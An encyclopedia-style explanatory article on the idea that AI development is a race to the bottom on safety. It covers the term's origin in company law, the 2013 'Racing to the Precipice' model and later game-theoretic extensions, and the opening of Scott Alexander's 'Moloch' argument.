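# How AI came to be described as a race to the bottom, 2013–2025

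## What a race to the bottom is, and who applied the idea to AI before 2013

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party, to gain an edge, gives up something they all value. Nobody keeps the edge, and all end up worse off. In artificial intelligence (AI), the parties are developers and they give up safety, which includes time for testing, limits on what a system may do, and the willingness to hold back a model that might be dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the idea mathematically, with unnamed "teams" in place of companies. Ten years later, people were accusing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of taking part in such a race.

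### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase began in American company law. A US company may incorporate in a state where it does little or no business, and that state collects its fees and sets the rules on how managers must treat shareholders. New Jersey drew companies with a permissive law, and Delaware copied it to attract them, according to the reference article *Race to the bottom*. New Jersey stopped competing when its governor, Woodrow Wilson, tightened the state's rules with seven statutes, but those statutes did not bind Delaware. By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware.

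Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that this sort of competition lowered standards overall, and Justice Louis Brandeis made the same point in a Supreme Court opinion a year later. William Cary criticized Delaware for this in the Yale Law Journal in 1974 and called for national standards. Other scholars of company law replied that competition could also raise standards, in a "race to the top", because companies need investors and a state might win business by offering rules that investors trust.

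Competition is a race to the bottom when the parties share a value they would all rather keep, giving it up brings an advantage over those who keep it, and nobody can use law, contract or threat to make the others keep it. States that cut taxes to attract employers are in such a race if they all need the revenue and no higher authority sets a minimum rate.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each trying to build a very powerful AI. A safe one is worth 10 to whoever builds it first and nothing to the other. If both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first. A developer that cuts corners always beats a careful one, but its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which leaves both with nothing. Each cell gives the average result for A, then for B.

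| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A cuts corners | 7, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by cutting corners and 5 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 3.5 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut corners and get 3.5 each, although both would prefer the 5 each they would get if both were careful. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. The bottom-right cell is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that turned careful by itself would fall from 3.5 to 0. When both cut corners, each still has an even chance of finishing first, and the only change is the added 30% risk.

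The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of disaster rises to 60%, cutting corners against a careful rival is worth only 4, less than the 5 from staying careful. Mutual care is then also an equilibrium, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The same thing happens if each developer gets half the value, 5, from a safe AI that its rival builds, because mutual care is then worth 7.5 to each and cutting corners alone is worth 7. In the original table, an enforceable fine of 4 for cutting corners would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Much of the later argument about AI is over which of these games the developers are playing.

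### Technology races and arms races

Writers in this literature often confuse the race to the bottom with two other kinds of race. A technology race is a contest to reach an invention first, and it ends when someone does. The effort to build the first atomic bomb was a technology race, even though the product was a weapon. In an arms race, rivals keep trying to stay stronger than one another, with no fixed end, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built up their missiles in the following decades.

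"Race to the bottom" describes what competitors sacrifice, so one can occur in a technology race, an arms race or some other contest. In a technology race where speed comes entirely from better engineers, competitors sacrifice no safety. AI is hard to classify because the kind of contest depends on how the technology develops. If somebody builds a vastly capable system from scratch, the contest looks like a technology race. If years of intermediate, saleable systems come first, companies will compete to have the best current one, which is closer to an arms race. Armstrong and colleagues use all three terms within eight pages.

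The mixing matters because evidence that companies are hurrying does not prove that they are lowering their standards. Rivalry does not always make them hurry, either. In an economic model in *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) use "race to the bottom" only for the case in which a first-mover advantage makes firms deploy AI too early. They also find an opposite failure, in which firms delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

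### Why the first builder was supposed to win everything

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2014), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defined AGI by its adaptability. Such an AI could pursue its goals across a very wide range of situations as reliably as the computer Deep Blue pursues checkmate in chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A hard takeoff, or "foom" to some of these writers, is a very fast jump from modest AI to superintelligence that leaves little time to react. A singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that can prevent rivals from arising. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm contrast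 a singleton with a world in which several AIs compete.

A 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good links these terms. He proposed that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts his argument and says that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before anyone could develop adequate safety measures.

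Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an intelligence explosion would make a short lead more important militarily. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the United States had only a brief monopoly. During an intelligence explosion, a state a few months behind could be many generations behind in technology. The leader might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals safely, which would leave very little benefit in coming second.

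The economist Robin Hanson did not accept this assumption. In Miller's *Singularity Rising*, he could not see why one human-level AI should outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. He argued the point with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a debate that MIRI (2013) published as a book. If Hanson is right and many firms each improve a small part of a large industry, a developer that comes second still does well, so developers gain less by cutting corners.

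### The first applications to AI

Worry about an arms race in advanced AI predates most writing about AI safety. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference, Mark Gubrud warned that automated arms production would push roughly equal powers to build up their forces and strike first. The paper was mainly about nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, but this warning included an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud thought a leading nation was unlikely to use its head start to prevent competitors from arising, because nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, democratic politicians would probably lack the nerve, and the targets would be hurrying to catch up. Yudkowsky called the paper "the only halfway sane analysis I've seen" of the subject, in a remark quoted in Billy Brown's mailing-list message *RE: Major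 Technologies* (1999).

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk appeared in 2008, in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the topic to cite. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects, a majoritarian one needs most people to go along, and a small group can carry out a local one by itself. He thought halting a dangerous technology usually required unanimity, which he called impossible. He also thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so the outcome might depend on whichever mind first crossed some threshold. On this view, somebody had to build a safe AI on the first attempt, before anyone else built one "to a lower standard".

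That is close to a race argument, and it explains why the people around Yudkowsky cared so much about who came first. But the danger in the chapter comes mostly from careless builders who mistakenly believe that their AI will be friendly. He does not ask whether a builder who understood the danger would take the risk anyway because a rival was close behind.

In the abstract of *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman described a dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow AI down and enthusiasts who replied that competition between regulatory jurisdictions would defeat such regulation. The enthusiasts' reply applies the company-law argument to countries instead of New Jersey and Delaware. Shulman approached the dispute as an arms control problem and asked where the usual comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

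Two years later Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, who both later co-authored the 2013 model, gave a fuller answer. They argued that developing AI might itself cause a catastrophe, whereas the main danger of nuclear weapons lay in their use. They also stated outright the central claim of the race-to-the-bottom argument, that rivals face a collective action problem wherever speed trades against safety, because an accident would threaten everyone while the benefits of finishing first would go to the winner. For example, more computing power lets AI systems run faster and in greater numbers, which speeds up research but also makes close human supervision infeasible. They added that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most careless attitude to it, would be the most likely to take the lead.

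States would therefore have more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but it would be harder to reach. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment. AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled people and computers, so inspection would have to be extremely intrusive, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish. All the competitors they described were governments. A reader commenting under the online abstract asked whether a corporate arms race was worth considering too, and mentioned IBM.

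James Miller, an economist at Smith College, took up the corporate case in 2012 in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*. He imagines a firm whose attempt at AGI can end in failure, in riches for its investors, or in a foom that destroys the value of money, perhaps by destroying humanity. A foom would make a share in the firm and a government bond equally worthless, so a self-interested investor ignores that outcome when choosing between them. Miller compares two research plans, one with a 50% chance of riches and a 50% chance of failure, the other with a 1% chance of each and a 98% chance of foom. If foom does not occur, the share beats the bond half the time under both plans, so the investor should be equally willing to fund either.

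In the MIRI interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller argued that investors might fund something that could kill them. One small investor's refusal changes almost nothing, he said, because somebody else will supply the money or another firm will do the work. The investor bears the danger either way and may as well share in the gains.

Miller then adds rival firms. Each must decide how powerful to make its AI without knowing how powerful an AI people can control. If the safe limit is low, another firm's AI will probably destroy the world anyway, so each firm should plan for a high limit, in which case a more powerful AI is the better choice. Each firm expects the others to reason the same way, which leads it to make its AI more powerful still. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma above, this mechanism does not require a firm to gain a lead by taking the risk. But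 Miller shows that the effect disappears if the firms' disasters are perfectly correlated, and becomes ambiguous if each firm's riches shrink as more firms succeed. This second complication clearly raises the risk only for military rivals, who would suffer greatly from the other side's success.

In a reply printed with the chapter, Hanson said that all this was true but only as useful as its assumptions, which he found extreme. He also pointed out that controlling shareholders manage 83.2% of private firms, and that such owners would probably think about a world where money had lost its value. Miller conceded that his analysis "does become worthless" for anyone who sufficiently discounts a foom, but he thought there was a significant chance of one within days of the first human-level AI.

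By 2012 the claim that rivalry could make AI more dangerous had been made in print about both states and firms. Nobody had yet worked out how much safety competing developers would give up, or whether a third competitor, a friendlier rival or better information would make them give up more. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had promised a model of roughly that kind, in which the risk would depend on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times, how much speed developers could gain by accepting more risk, and how strongly each side wanted to be the one to build safe AI first. There was also no evidence from behaviour, and all of these authors reasoned from assumptions about projects that did not yet exist.

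## The argument that competition makes careful teams cut safety: the 2013 model and Bostrom's book

The model that Shulman and Armstrong promised in 2011 appeared in October 2013, with Bostrom as a third author. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued it as a technical report. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites. Unlike the careless builders in Yudkowsky's chapter, every team in this model understands the danger, and competition alone leads them to take risks.

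### The set-up

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

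A team gets a payoff of 1 for building a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a very weak team can drop every precaution and still lose to most careful rivals. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

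"Racing to the Precipice" looks for the Nash equilibrium of this game. It suggests that teams might get there gradually, each trimming its safety a little in response to the others.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

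The teams have the same information, so suppose they all choose the same safety level, s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount, ε.

1. The cut turns a loss into a win whenever the team's capability falls short of its best rival's by less than ε. The team's capability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ.
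2. A win is worth s to the team, because that is the chance that its AI is safe. A rival's win is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/µ.
3. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss. That gives es/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

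When µ is at least en, teams choose full safety and there is no risk. When µ is smaller, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 0.4, so the risk is 60%. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning is worth 0.4, so the team gains 0.002. But it also loses 0.01 in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.002, which cancels the gain. At full safety, the same cut would gain 0.005 and lose only 0.002, so no team would stay at full safety.

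The derivation also shows why extra rivals are dangerous. A small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals will probably lose, and it faces the extra danger from its own AI only if it wins.

All the teams make the same cut in safety, so none gains an edge and each still wins one time in n. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a team's average payoff as the expected safety of the winning AI multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. For the five teams above, that comes to 0.08 each, compared with 0.2 each if all had stayed fully safe, which makes this a race to the bottom in the strict sense.

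### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can take more care than a weak one and still compete. Under the simplest rule of this kind, every team sets its safety at the same fraction, k, of its capability. Each team's score is then (1 − k)x, so the most capable team always wins.

A team that cuts its safety by ε now overtakes any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own. This raises its chance of winning, which was (x/µ)^(n−1), by a proportion of (n − 1)ε/((1 − k)x). Winning is worth ekx more to the team than losing, but the cut again lowers its payoff by ε whenever it would have won anyway. When the expected gain equals the expected loss, x cancels out and leaves (n − 1)ek = 1 − k. The fraction is therefore k = 1/(en − e + 1), and a team is fully safe once its capability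 reaches en − e + 1.

With two teams at full enmity, k is one half. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with almost no capability takes almost no precautions. The weak team has learned that it will probably lose, so cutting corners costs it little. Averaging over the possible winners gives these risks:

- 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) if µ is at or above it

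If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s and enmity is e, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, but it gets 0.2 by letting the leader win. Averaged over the possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is at or above e, the paper's formula adds (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

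### The size of the risk

The table applies these formulas to four cases. Each percentage is the probability that the race ends in disaster.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

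At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, most of all in the no-information case. In the no-information and all-known cases, an extra team always raises the risk unless it stays at zero. When capabilities are private (the middle column), an extra team can lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% when µ = 2, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when µ = 6. The risk can fall because only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

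With two teams and µ = 2, halving enmity from its maximum cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when teams also know each other's. Lowering enmity never increases the risk in the model. "Racing to the Precipice" says that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggests that people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

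Surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest condition, and it carries no risk in three of the four rows of the table. Those zero risks depend partly on the assumption that a team taking full precautions runs no risk. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other numbers. With two teams at full enmity, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge, and it is more dangerous once µ exceeds 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas put the crossover at µ = 5/3, which is why the ranking reverses between the last two rows. In the last row, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of two thirds when it knows only its own capability, but it would choose full safety if it could see that it led by 0.5.

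When skill counts for a lot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if every team turns out weak, and the chance of that falls rapidly as µ grows. With public knowledge, one close rival is enough to make the winner take risks. "Racing to the Precipice" called this result an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. The paper judged the field in 2013 to be close to the no-information case, which implied that the danger would grow as developers learned what building AI required.

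They based their advice on the formulas and offered it cautiously. Funders could favour research in which taking risks brings little advantage, and groups could merge. Teams might share what they know when skill and enmity both matter little and otherwise keep it secret, although secrecy would make it harder to build the trust needed for agreements.

### Bostrom's "race dynamic"

Bostrom put the argument into words in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that reached far more people than the technical report. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, summarized the chapter in *Superintelligence 28* in March 2015. If several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety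 for a better chance of winning. Bostrom called this a race dynamic. As in the 2013 model, a team's performance depends on its capability minus a penalty for its precautions.

Bostrom's main remedy was collaboration. Projects that worked together could spend more on safety, share ideas about it, and go more slowly, giving everyone else time to respond. They would also avoid any other damage a hostile race might do and spread the benefits more fairly. He thought rivals might find it easier than expected to agree on sharing, because a second fortune is worth less to its owner than the first. He was less sure this would hold if money could buy extra time to enjoy it. In the terms of the 2013 model, a credible promise to share lowers e, since each team has less to lose from a rival's success.

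The chapter also describes difficulties with collaboration. An international project might need nearly unattainable security, to the point of almost complete isolation from the world. Collaboration before AI is developed might not lead to collaboration afterwards. And if the winner of a race would become a singleton, a world that failed to cooperate before AI might still end up with a single decision-maker.

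Another problem was that agreement is easiest early on, when nobody knows who stands to gain most from it, but few people then think the matter important enough to negotiate over. For the meantime, Bostrom suggested spreading what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

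Brundage, then at Arizona State University, thought AI researchers would do well to adopt this principle. But he pointed out that calls to build values into technology were not new, and he found nothing in the book on how to achieve collaboration in a competitive market. For instance, Bostrom had mentioned that AI companies might invest in one another but had not explained what would make them do it. A member of Grace's group wrote that everyone would support the principle before superintelligence existed, but that whoever pulled ahead would then refuse to share. The 2013 model supports that worry to some extent, because a promise that doesn't change the teams' payoffs would not change the equilibrium.

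Another member, a software developer, doubted that a large international project could write good software, since the best work tends to come from small teams of people who know each other well. The developer proposed a single core team with outside teams checking its code, which would keep some of the safety benefit without the committee.

### Objections to the model

Readers began criticizing the 2013 paper as soon as it appeared. One complained in an online discussion that it leaves out reputation. This reader argued that skimping on safety saves money but a reputation for accidents and security failures loses customers, and that car makers fit air bags because buyers want them. The reader suspected that the model included the factors that produce a race and omitted those that produce cooperation. Others replied that a firm can manage its reputation without behaving well, by threatening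 critics with lawsuits or hiding its failures, as the Soviet Union tried to do after the Chernobyl accident.

The objection is fair for small, visible failures, which would make cutting corners more expensive than it is in the model. It is much weaker for the disaster in the model, which would leave nobody to buy from a more careful competitor. Reputation therefore helps only if lesser accidents come first and the public learns of them.

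Grace raised a more technical problem with Bostrom's description. If precautions brought a team no benefit, it would never take them, even without competition. In reality the winner benefits from its own precautions, because winning is not worthwhile if the world is ruined. Bostrom wrote that a race might reduce safety to the minimum, but Grace noted that in many models it would only reduce safety below the level people would want.

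The derivation above supports her. The gain from a small cut in safety is ε × es/µ, which shrinks as s falls, because winning is worth less when the AI is likely to cause a disaster. The incentive to cut further disappears before safety reaches zero, unless µ is zero and skill has no effect. So the 2013 paper predicts too little safety, and the size of the shortfall depends on three numbers that nobody has measured.

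In comments that Grace printed in *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage challenged the central assumption that safety and performance trade off. He argued that AI was already in an arms race between firms and states, and that the model was probably too simple to fit it. Customers might reward ethical companies, and many researchers seemed to care about safety. If the field moved towards systems that work closely with people over long periods, safety might be part of what made a system good, and better AI firms might then invest heavily in it out of self-interest. He also thought Bostrom's proposals depended on AI being fairly easy to improve once the right approach appeared. A secretive international project would make less sense if AI took decades of gradual work.

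A reader in the group replied that this didn't matter in practice. The reader argued that things will go well without anyone's help where incentives already favour safety, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where incentives discourage it. That is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but it does not rebut Brundage, who was asking how likely the bad case is. If precautions improve a product, the score is no longer c − s and the derivation fails.

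### How later models changed the results

The 2013 paper listed several ways to refine its model, including less precise information, enmity that differs between teams, and a process that unfolds over time. Later researchers made some of these changes and also dropped other assumptions.

#### Information about rivals

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add chance to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a higher score improves a state's odds of winning. At m = 0, each state has an equal chance whatever its score. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

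Luck makes races safer, because a state has little reason to give up safety for a better score if the score hardly affects the result. When no state knows its capability, or each knows only its own, the risk always rises with m, the decisiveness of the race, unless the risk is zero. The proven result is weaker when capabilities are public. In that case, the risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in one close to a coin toss.

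The finding that ignorance is safer than private knowledge still holds, but public knowledge is the worst case only when enmity is high and the race is decisive. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, two states that can see they are close both raise their safety quickly as luck becomes more important, because small cuts in safety no longer gain them much. States that cannot see each other adjust more slowly.

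Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, which publicly revealed a close contest and led the United States to hurry its own satellite into orbit four months later. They chose these cases to fit the theory, and the missile build-up was an arms race, not a technology race. The cases show that a state's beliefs about its rival change how hard it competes, but they are weak evidence about how much safety it gives up.

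The same article also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's system can cause harm too, each side relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer itself. When both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is total and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless it would have chosen full safety in that case.

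#### Close races and laggards

In the 2013 model with public information, the danger is greatest when the second-place team is close behind the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a clear gap can be more dangerous. In their model, two states improve their knowledge of a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. They can deploy the most powerful version they can build or a weaker one they understand better. The technology is perfectly safe at the highest of three knowledge levels, so waiting has some value.

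A state that is behind can give up, catch up or gamble. Whether it gambles depends on its enmity, e, and on what the authors call low-tech performance, p, which is the chance that deploying the weaker technology ends the contest one way or the other. Their result compares the least dangerous equilibrium in each situation:

- If e × p is above a certain threshold, a gap between the two states is more dangerous than a tie.
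- If e × p is below that threshold but more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, a tie is more dangerous.
- If e × p is no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, neither carries any risk.

The paper proves this for cases where cautious deployment is safe enough, all-out deployment has an intermediate risk, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. Its calculations suggest that something similar holds more widely. A laggard is dangerous when it hates losing and still has a real chance of winning by cutting corners, but it waits if it is hopelessly behind or does not much mind losing.

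*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental evidence that points the same way. Opponents' behaviour and a player's position in the race both affected how safely people developed. However, the race was short and stylized, the danger fell on the individual player rather than on everyone, and the main findings came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered.

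Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a cautious deployment has a 5% chance of disaster. If an all-out deployment has a risk of just over 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back. If safety research brings that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy all-out at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further safety improvements then reduce it. The 2013 result on enmity holds up better, since higher enmity in this model either increases the risk or has no effect on it.

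#### The number of competitors

Economists returned to the number of rivals in 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their computing power between research and other uses. Each lab gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab instead brings its own fixed danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

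In Gan's main example, three competing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. The size of that difference deserves caution because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the competition so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The example illustrates how much risk a race of that speed would add if the scenario were right.

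Gan's conclusion about openness seems to contradict the 2013 warning. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. But Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn who is ahead, whereas Gan considers sharing the findings themselves, which leaves no team ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave things out. They also help foreign rivals.

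#### Whether fear of disaster restrains anyone

The models differ on whether a larger catastrophe makes developers more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared loss is. Each expects to suffer the same loss whoever deploys, so it cancels out of the decision and gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Miller's investors ignored a foom for much the same reason.

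That conclusion depends on the rival pressing ahead regardless. Armstrong and colleagues had each team choose its level of safety once, so no team could respond to another's restraint. Commenters on the 2013 paper saw this as a weakness, and one pointed out that a lab's leaders might become far more careful if they came to believe their current work was dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. Stopping ends any further danger, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

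If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger of advancing further outweighs the extra profit a firm would gain if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is slow enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, though. When a firm is moderately unsure whether its rival is rational, faster detection can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first, and an equilibrium in which both stop early may disappear until detection becomes faster still.

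Two months later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) let firms pause and restart while safety research advanced at a steady rate. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and the danger grows with the gap. When the danger is low compared with the profits, the firms race, and no equilibrium of the main kind studied has two level firms keeping pace with safety permanently. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that starts racing can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

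## The argument that unchecked competition destroys whatever it does not reward: "Moloch" and multipolar traps

In July 2014, nine months after the 2013 model appeared, Scott Alexander published a much broader argument about competition in *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He asked why arrangements that everybody hates survive, and answered that competition can make people give up things they value even when all of them can see it happening and none of them wants it.

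Alexander called such a situation a multipolar trap and the forces behind it Moloch. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrifice children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch stands for a civilization of prisons, machines and money. He thought picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge of it.

### A value traded for an edge

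Alexander's general principle has four steps:

1. People compete for something, such as profit, votes or territory.
2. One of them finds a way to do better by giving up something else that they all value.
3. The others do the same, or they lose and disappear.
4. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the value.

He thought the process would then repeat with the next value, until competitors had nothing left to trade away.

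One of his examples comes from his older piece, which he reposted in 2017 as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm by $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand farms wipes out the profit. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. The table shows what a farm earns as more of its neighbours switch their filters off.

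| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

The lake example is another prisoner's dilemma, with a thousand farmers as the players. A farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 a month and loses only $1 to the extra waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 each farm would earn if everyone filtered. A voluntary pact doesn't help, because each farmer does best by staying out while the others sign. Alexander's solution was for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who pollutes. On his numbers, a fine of $300 a month would be enough to remove the gain from polluting.

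The other example doesn't require anyone to calculate anything. A few rats reach an island with plenty of food, and they have time to make art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and after that some rats in each generation starve. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. The rats that keep making art leave fewer descendants, so after enough generations no artists remain, even though no rat decided that art was worth sacrificing. There are still ten thousand rats, and they are just as hungry as before.

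Alexander gave eight more examples of this kind, including arms races, cancer and competition between garment factories. The tenth was the contest between governments to attract business, which he said had "stolen the name" "race to the bottom" even though it described all ten. He treated four further cases separately, among them science and the US Congress. In these, some outside pressure such as social stigma keeps the competition from getting worse, but anyone who tried to improve matters alone would lose out.

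### Four brakes, and how technology could release them

The argument alone implies that everyone would already be living like the rats. Alexander named four things that prevent this, and he expected technology to weaken each of them.

The first is excess resources. After a windfall, competitors can spend resources on things that bring no advantage. Alexander compared the present age to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when scavengers eat well until they have multiplied enough to finish it. The food supply has stayed ahead of the human population partly because children take so long to raise. Software can copy itself as fast as somebody can supply the hardware, so a population of machines could use up any surplus quickly.

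Physical limits also restrain the harm competition does. A slave owner who refuses his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable well before it reaches its worst. But drugs could reduce the need for sleep, and robots don't need it at all.

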